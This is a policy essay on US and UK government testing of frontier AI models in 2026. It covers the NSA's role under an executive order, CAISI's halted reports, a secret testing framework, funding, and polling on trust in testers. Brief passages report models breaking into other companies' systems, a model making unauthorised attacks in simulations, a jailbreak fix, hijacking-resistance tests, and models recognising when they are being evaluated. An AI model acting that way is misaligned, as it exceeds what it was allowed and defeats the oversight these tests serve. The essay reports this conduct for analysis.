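| Decide whether a model meets the threshold | The director of the NSA | The national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and Pentagon officials |
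| Give the government access to a covered model | The developer, if it chooses to take part | – |
| Choose the "trusted partners" that get early access | The developer and the government together | – |

Suppose, for example, that the agencies tested models on 20 simulated networks and set the threshold at five successful attacks. A developer could ask whether a model it was still building would count as covered. The NSA's director would decide, and the government would share its assessment with the developer "as appropriate". The public would not learn the threshold or the number of networks.

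The order asks the developer of a covered model to give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. These partners might be companies that run critical infrastructure and want to strengthen their defences before attackers can use the model. The 30 days therefore count back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

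The order does not mention CAISI. Its parent agency, NIST, advises on designing the tests and setting the threshold, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about a particular model. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. But the new tests cover only hacking, so the order did not take away CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons.

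The NSA is qualified for this job because it knows how skilled attackers work, from spying on foreign communications and helping protect the government's most sensitive systems. But it has an interest in using the models it judges. According to Mitchell, it was reportedly already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, when only about 40 organisations had access. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

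In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with "no outside validation". Strictly, the order has three agencies set the standard, but the NSA is one of them and nobody outside the government has to check their work. The federation proposed having research centres that already do secret work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Pentagon, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

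The Congressional Research Service also noted that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review period might be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money for the work.

### The halt to model reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo, the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the President's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort" but neither confirmed nor denied the halt. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and sharing its results within the government.

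By November the Associated Press was reporting as fact, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. It added that Congress had begun asking why in August. The claim that publication had stopped was too broad, because in July CAISI had published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, Kimi K3. Either the instruction had exceptions from the start or officials later made some for Chinese models.

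CAISI had not published a full evaluation of an American model even before June, so the halt changed little about the reports that reached the public. If the Journal's account is right, the public mainly lost the chance to see results on American models just as CAISI had gained access to more of them. Britain had published the results of its hacking tests on Mythos Preview in April, but the American government had published no equivalent.

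The halt did not apply to guidance for others on how to test AI. In August NIST asked for comments on a framework that organisations could use to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The centre published its draft on measuring uplift on 24 November. Such a document could help a university or company run a better experiment, but it does not report whether a model already on sale would help someone make a weapon.

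In a letter dated 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials, Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish again (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help the whole field of AI research. But he also supported the NSA's new role, wanted the two agencies to work together, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". His examples of useful work were CAISI's reports on DeepSeek. Reports of that kind appeared again in July, so Budd may have got much of what he wanted, although the results on American models stayed private.

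### Anthropic's models go offline

Soon after the reported halt, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took the company's Fable and Mythos models offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime", less than two weeks after Trump signed an order that disclaimed one. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who did not directly oversee AI testing.

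CAISI seems to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer reported that the centre had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but that the outcome depended on a contest among people close to the President. They included Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

The centre had more to do once the models were offline. Fall held technical meetings in Washington, and Commerce Department teams led the talks on fixing a jailbreak, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Officials from the NSA, the Treasury and the White House also took part. The models were back online by early July. This suggests the government valued the Commerce Department's technical advice, even if it had not relied on CAISI's results when deciding to act.

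The officials above CAISI disagreed with each other. Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. White House control of testing therefore meant that several officials, some from other departments, were competing for influence.

Transformer also noted that the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer problems because it has a smaller staff. It may also have reported problems privately to the companies or to other agencies, so the documents are an unreliable measure of its skill.

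### Fall resigns

Fall resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed this to Axios and announced that Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, would also be CAISI's acting director. An unnamed department official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. But in announcing the appointment in April, the department's spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership Fall would bring. The department may have planned a short appointment without saying so, or it may have come up with that explanation after the resignation because it was convenient.

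The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the centre still had no permanent director. Raman was running all of NIST, so nobody was leading the centre full-time while officials decided how the government would test frontier models.

### A framework only participants could read

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalized the voluntary tests that Trump ordered in June. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In the days before, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

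The next day officials presented the testing framework to companies at the White House. Those at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said that only participating companies would receive the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the framework was still unpublished in September.

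The executive order did not require this much secrecy. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the tests but not the voluntary framework. A White House official replied that the lack of classification did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The administration could have kept the test questions and threshold secret while publishing the procedure, such as how long a review takes and how a company becomes a trusted partner.

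People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Excluding open models is odd from a safety point of view, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so testing beforehand matters more. But a scheme for giving trusted partners a head start is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download. The strongest open models are also mostly Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for review by the NSA.

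American developers outside the meeting were at a disadvantage because they had to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had warned they might. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests, though this does not show that the large companies wrote the rules. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the day of the meeting. But they could now question officials about the framework, which smaller competitors and independent researchers could not read.

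### "Super intelligence" and the White House

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

CAISI became CAISSI at about this time, and Reuters was using the new name by 12 October. The change did not give the centre a new mission or limit it to "superintelligence", which AI researchers usually take to mean AI that far surpasses human abilities. Unlike the 2025 renaming, it mainly followed a change in the government's vocabulary.

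According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made this necessary. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If that is right, the White House began helping to run it at about the time Burns lost the job, and with the commerce secretary's consent.

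The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November described a looser arrangement, in which the centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. The Information's sources were officials in the White House and the Commerce Department. The two groups had different reasons to talk, so their agreement makes it more likely that the White House had gained influence over the centre, though the details remain uncertain. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, which officially still belonged to NIST.

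In October Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal work on AI. He announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy as well, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The reports on CAISSI did not make clear whether its officials would also answer to Clayton.

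### Secrecy and influence

Secrecy can keep criminals from learning about flaws that nobody has fixed yet. It can also stop developers from training a model on the test questions, or adjusting it to score just below the threshold. But these are better reasons to hide test questions and attack methods than to hide every result. The British institute had published Mythos Preview's success rates, which shows that a government can publicly describe a model's hacking ability without releasing everything it knows.

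Being closer to the White House could also help the centre. Its tests apparently had little influence when officials acted against Anthropic in June. Staff who worked directly with Kratsios and Cairncross would have a better chance of getting their results read before a decision. Supporters of the move also hoped for more money. The centre's annual budget had not changed by November, but this is weak evidence against them, because Congress sets budgets once a year and the reported move was only weeks old.

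Critics worried that officials might change or bury results to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do this work. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. The halt gave critics a more specific reason for concern because Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly ordered it, would now supervise some of the testers.

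None of these critics or news reports identified a test result that officials had altered or buried to protect a company. That is only slightly reassuring, because even if an original result leaked, outsiders would have no published report to compare it with. The halt also made the centre's silence about a model harder to interpret. Silence is mildly good news when a tester normally publishes serious problems, but once officials have told it not to publish, silence could mean that it found nothing, found something alarming, or never tested the model.

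Budd wanted the government to publish what it safely could, and the Federation of American Scientists wanted more people with security clearances to check the secret standards. Officials could adopt both proposals without revealing how to carry out an attack.

### Money and the House bill

The centre's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer calculated that UK AISI had almost six times as much money even after counting the centre's federal loan, and more than three times the staff. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

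On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had promised such a bill in early 2025, sponsored it. The bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Even the full amount would be less than the $26 million the Institute for Progress thought a basic version of the centre needed.

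Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure and promised to work on it. According to Transformer, a House rule had prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for a president to abolish, and might help it recruit people who worry about losing their jobs after an election. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered a different department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. But neither Roll Call nor Transformer described any provision that would require the centre to publish its results or stop the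 White House from supervising its staff.

The committee's vote is the latest reported step, and the full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

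## By December 2026: which camps accept government testing, and on what terms

The unanimous committee vote for Obernolte's bill showed that Republicans and Democrats could agree to keep a government testing body, even while the White House was taking over its work. Surveys in Britain and the United States also find broad public support for testing, though voters may approve of a testing body after reading only two sentences about it, and approving of tests is easier than believing an unwelcome result. Public trust also doesn't mean that the researchers, campaigners and officials who lead the argument about AI trust the tests. For example, a researcher who has argued for years that models are harmless will search a testing body's warnings for mistakes.

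### The public's first choice is independent experts

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological rivalry with China, asked American adults who should test AI systems for safety before release. Independent experts were the clear favourites (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Two other surveys asked Americans whom they trusted to govern or regulate AI, which is a wider job than testing. One was by Fathom (2025), a non-profit that works on AI governance. The other, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people to pick the three bodies they trusted most.

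| Survey | Question | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI before release? | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom, 2025 | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | 56% | 35% | 50% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Whom do you most trust to regulate AI? | 48% | 33% (a new federal agency) | 21% |

People could favour more than one answer in each survey, so choosing experts did not mean rejecting the government. The surveys differ on whether government or companies come second. In a separate Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 American adults in September 2026, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

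Neither government institute fits neatly into these categories, because both employ specialists but are controlled by ministers or the President's appointees. Someone who chose "independent experts" might have counted UK AISI's researchers among them, or might have wanted people outside government. Navigator's question specified experts outside both government and the industry, which excludes the institutes.

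The main British evidence is a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) reports that when asked who should be most responsible for making sure people use AI safely, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing it. People under 45 preferred the companies, while those over 55 preferred a regulator. In the same survey, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. UK AISI is not a regulator and cannot do this, so these answers show demand for a stronger body more than confidence in the existing one.

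The Ada Lovelace Institute polled another 1,928 British adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reported that 82% supported mandatory safety testing and 89% thought independent regulation of AI was important. But 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when it regulated AI. That concern applies to any tester that answers to ministers, even if its staff are highly skilled.

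A poll for the Internet Watch Foundation, which campaigns against child sexual abuse material, found that four in five British adults wanted mandatory tests for harms before AI is released (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*). Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025, *Artificial intelligence*) linked British people's attitudes to AI with their political orientation.

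### Parties, presidents and wording

American support for testing seems to depend partly on who is in the White House. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, polled 1,000 Americans with the survey company YouGov on 7 May 2026, when officials were considering a formal review of new models. The institute's *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% of voters supported the White House's proposal to check AI systems for safety and 4% opposed it. Support was 90% among Trump voters and 79% among Kamala Harris voters.

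The researchers had expected Harris voters to be less keen on a proposal from Trump's White House. When they then asked about testing for national security and for effects on children and families, without mentioning the White House, the gap disappeared. The questions also differed in other ways, so dropping the White House may not fully explain the change. But the result suggests that some Americans judge a safety test partly by the politician in charge of it, and the gap might reverse under a future Democratic president.

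A month later the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the only question in any of these polls known to name the American centre, CAISI. Respondents read a description of CAISI's work, a statement that a future administration could abolish it, and arguments for and against establishing it in law. Overall, 64% supported establishing it in law and 17% opposed it. Support was almost the same among Democrats (67%) and Republicans (66%), but lower among independents (57%), 29% of whom were unsure.

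Many respondents had probably not heard of CAISI before the pollsters described it to them as a body that tests AI for dangers such as bioweapons. The question did not mention that officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing model reports, news of which had appeared the day before the survey began. The 64% therefore supported the centre as described, and may have had no opinion of its record.

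Support also depends heavily on how the question is worded. The same survey found 59% support for government tests when the question included the objection that they could give officials too much influence and slow American companies down. When it asked people to choose between mandatory safety measures and no regulation, 78% chose the safety measures. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) claims that every oversight measure tested had over 65% support among Republicans, but its own figures show smaller Republican majorities for required government review (62%) and government-led standards (61%).

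In this survey, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government testing. With roughly 350 people in each party, chance alone could produce a gap that large, although the gap between Trump and Harris voters in May was in the same direction. Age made a clearer difference than party on some questions. Half of voters under 35 preferred required government review to a voluntary process, compared with 65% of all voters. This resembles the British finding that younger people looked to companies before regulators.

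### When the government and a company disagree

A survey on 18 and 19 June comes closer to measuring whether people would accept a disputed result. The polling company Verasight questioned 1,690 American adults soon after Lutnick's export controls had taken Anthropic's models offline. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80% would let the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk". That wording presupposes that the finding is correct. When the pollsters asked who should have the final say if the government and companies disagreed about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% the companies, and 35% were unsure.

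On another question, about an actual dispute, 30% said they trusted the government more than Anthropic to determine whether a model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Among those who chose a side, about two in three trusted the government. The three questions offered different answer choices, so the fall from 80% to 49% to 30% doesn't precisely measure a loss of trust. Most of those who stopped backing the government became unsure instead of siding with the companies.

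In the same survey, 89% supported making companies publish their safety test results, and as many supported independent review before release. By then the American centre was testing models for the government but not publishing its findings on American ones. The survey suggests that publishing results would help undecided people make up their minds.

A separate CBS News poll found a more general doubt. Most Americans did not expect government policy to ensure that people use AI appropriately, though Republicans were divided. People with this doubt can still want the government to have power over AI.

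### Optimists

Navigator found that 57% of Americans who love AI also want more regulation of it. Some AI optimists in the administration wanted more than voluntary tests too. In spring 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that companies should release AI systems after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", the Institute for Family Studies reported. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine.

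President Trump preferred something weaker. The order he signed in June stated that it did not create a mandatory licence. On 29 September he announced an agreement with Silicon Valley leaders under which the industry would regulate itself, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. The executives accepted voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, and the government imposed no new federal rules. Optimists who oppose state testing on principle may like this arrangement because it leaves the decisions with companies. They object to delay and to official power over private firms, so even a perfectly accurate government test would not satisfy them.

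Other optimists care more about evidence. Yann LeCun welcomed UK AISI in 2024, hoping for "hard data". The developer Eric Hartford dismissed CAISI's DeepSeek report as political but accepted its finding about Chinese censorship, which anyone with a copy of the model can check, unlike the results of CAISI's private benchmarks. Critics like Hartford want testers to be independent of politicians and rival companies, but they care more about being able to repeat the tests.

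Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre at NIST and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, has proposed something close to what Hartford wants. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he argued for standardised testing tools and safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". He pointed to an OpenAI system that had produced new mathematical results along with proofs that others could check. Safety tests rarely provide such conclusive evidence, so doubters need to see the tasks, settings and scores if the results are to persuade them.

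Both institutes keep some tasks private because models could more easily memorise published ones. As a compromise, the institutes could either let outside reviewers inspect private tests and publish a verdict, or release old tests after replacing them. An optimist who rejects every private test in advance would accept only tests that models may have memorised, which would tend to exaggerate what the models can do.

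### Pessimists

Some pessimists support the institutes. Yoshua Bengio advises UK AISI, and Jason Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy defended the American institute when its staff faced dismissal in 2025. Their support makes sense even if they doubt many of the institutes' reassurances, because a government warning is more likely to persuade ministers than one from a campaign group. ControlAI also sees value in the British institute but wants to turn it into a regulator that can enforce safety standards.

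The case against tests without such powers is that they can take the place of action. A company may let officials test its model, get a worrying report and release the model anyway, with what looks like official approval. Parker, who writes from the present-harms camp, described a similar problem with British policy. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In early 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it", and by December ministers had not proposed a bill. Having a testing institute made it easier for ministers to present the delay as careful preparation.

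That doesn't show the institute caused the delay. Without the institute, Parliament would have known less about what it might need to regulate, and UK AISI's findings on hacking were among the reasons people took the threat seriously in 2026. The objection is more persuasive as a criticism of ministers than of the testers, who have consistently refused to call any model safe.

Pessimists who demand proof of safety before release face a difficulty of their own, because the institutes' present tests can show danger much more easily than safety. Much of the public wants similar proof. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% of likely voters thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. In Britain, 89% told the Ada Lovelace Institute that companies should not launch AI products until they are "proved to be safe", even if this slows things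 down. Hassett used much the same language about models in general.

Medicine regulators set a standard of evidence that a company has to meet, without claiming that a drug can do no harm. A comparable AI regulator would have to decide how much testing is enough, with which tools and for how long. A good result could persuade pessimists who say what standard they would accept, but not those who treat every clean test as evidence of a hidden danger. Treating clean tests that way is easier to defend than it was in 2024, because some models recognise when testers are evaluating them.

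### Present-harms critics

Parker argues that AI should be "safe before sale", partly because the lack of rules makes it hard for buyers to test anything. A hospital or council that buys a product built on a frontier model usually cannot examine the model itself. Parker wants regulation to make companies deal with risks before passing them on to public services. A government institute could do some of that testing, but Parker's polling suggests people would want it to be independent of ministers and the technology industry.

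Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now had similarly said in 2025 that evaluation should be insulated from industry partnerships, and Serena Oduro had objected to the growing role of security agencies at CAISI. These critics could accept a finding that a model helps hackers and still deny that this is what the public most needs to know. They already reject the inference that a model that passes the security tests is safe to use on people, and UK AISI's warnings support them on that point.

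Some conservatives also want wider testing. The Institute for Family Studies asked voters about 11 kinds of harm, including damage to mental health, harm to the elderly and loss of privacy, and majorities wanted tests for all of them. Testing AI's effects on children and families had 87% support, compared with 88% for national security. Michael Toscano and colleagues at the institute concluded that Washington's policy establishment was more interested in protecting elite institutions than families. Like left-leaning critics, they think testing is too narrow, but they don't necessarily share those critics' concern about bias.

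UK AISI's work on criminal misuse and emotional attachment to chatbots meets some of these demands, but the institute does not focus on bias, so people who care mainly about discrimination have had few findings to accept or reject. If the institute tested hiring tools and found little bias, critics would have to decide whether they trusted its methods or trusted it only when it found problems.

### Security hawks

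Some hawks want a more independent tester than American policy currently provides. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that companies' voluntary commitments were a start, but that security would require enforceable standards and independent oversight. Two weeks later, Trump reached an agreement with the executives that relied on voluntary commitments. *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026), published by the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, likewise argued that frontier AI was exposing the limits of existing tests and of how the United States governs new risks.

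Others have mainly praised CAISI's work on China. Divyansh Kaushik and the Republicans Darin LaHood and Ted Budd all welcomed its findings on DeepSeek, which supported things they already believed or wanted to do. Their praise shows that they value the centre, but not that they would believe it if it contradicted them. A better test of their trust came in July 2026, when CAISI reported that China's GLM-5.2 had resisted a set of public hijacking attacks. Budd wrote his letter before that report appeared, so the letter isn't evidence of how he would treat a result that favoured a Chinese model.

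This camp cares more about testers' independence from the companies than from the security agencies, whose secret knowledge makes tests of weapons risks more credible. That preference may reduce support abroad for the American centre. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found in a survey of 25 countries that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. If a body close to the White House warns about a Chinese model, it may persuade members of Congress more easily than buyers in Brazil or Indonesia.

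### Why companies support the testers

Five leading American developers have testing agreements with the US centre, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. One explanation is that the companies find the tests useful. The tests draw on secret government knowledge, and those at UK AISI have found vulnerabilities in the companies' models. Outside testing also gives credibility to a company whose leaders most Americans distrust.

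The less flattering explanation is that voluntary tests place little burden on companies and help them avoid laws. Verasight found that 43% of Americans thought the regulations AI companies proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. September's agreement fits that suspicion because the executives made promises and avoided new federal rules. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for stricter safeguards and promised to slow work on the most advanced models, which is harder to explain as a way of escaping oversight. A sceptic could reply, as Deborah Raji did about licensing in 2023, that strict rules suit large companies that can afford to follow them.

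Both explanations predict that companies will support a testing body, so their support is poor evidence for either. How companies behave when cooperation is against their interests is better evidence. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British testers, and access stopped for 17 days. Whatever the companies thought of UK AISI, they gave way to pressure from a more powerful government.

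The September agreement could also give companies an alternative to government testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected that safety claims relied entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors that the companies had selected. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of the two government institutes, at least where they publish. But the federation was right that a company can shop for a lenient assessor, which it cannot do when a country has only one national testing institute. The federation's proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators, which could make them less dependent on the companies they test.

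### Unwelcome results

Few people have publicly accepted a finding from either institute that hurt their own case. Tom Quinn, who doubted the alarm about Mythos Preview, still accepted UK AISI's judgement that it was a step up from earlier models. The companies are clearer examples because they had more to lose. After UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations, OpenAI still gave the institute access to another unreleased model, though it may have done so partly to win support for its own assessment of how dangerous that model was.

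Anthropic confirmed the main facts of the Mythos 5 incident but disagreed with the institute about why newer models behaved better. A company can accept a tester's measurements but dispute its interpretation of them, and here the right interpretation was uncertain.

Officials in Washington have kept most findings on American models private, so they have had fewer chances to show that they would publicly accept an unwelcome result. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in October that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". The same standard applies to a government's verdict on those systems, and the White House could meet it by publishing a result that embarrassed an ally.

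Many sceptics who played down UK AISI's hacking results pointed out that nobody was defending the simulated networks. The institute has promised to add active defenders, and may do so soon. If a model takes over a defended network, the sceptics' response should show whether the missing defenders were their real objection. If the defenders stop every attack, pessimists, who had asked for this test, will have to decide how much the result reassures them.
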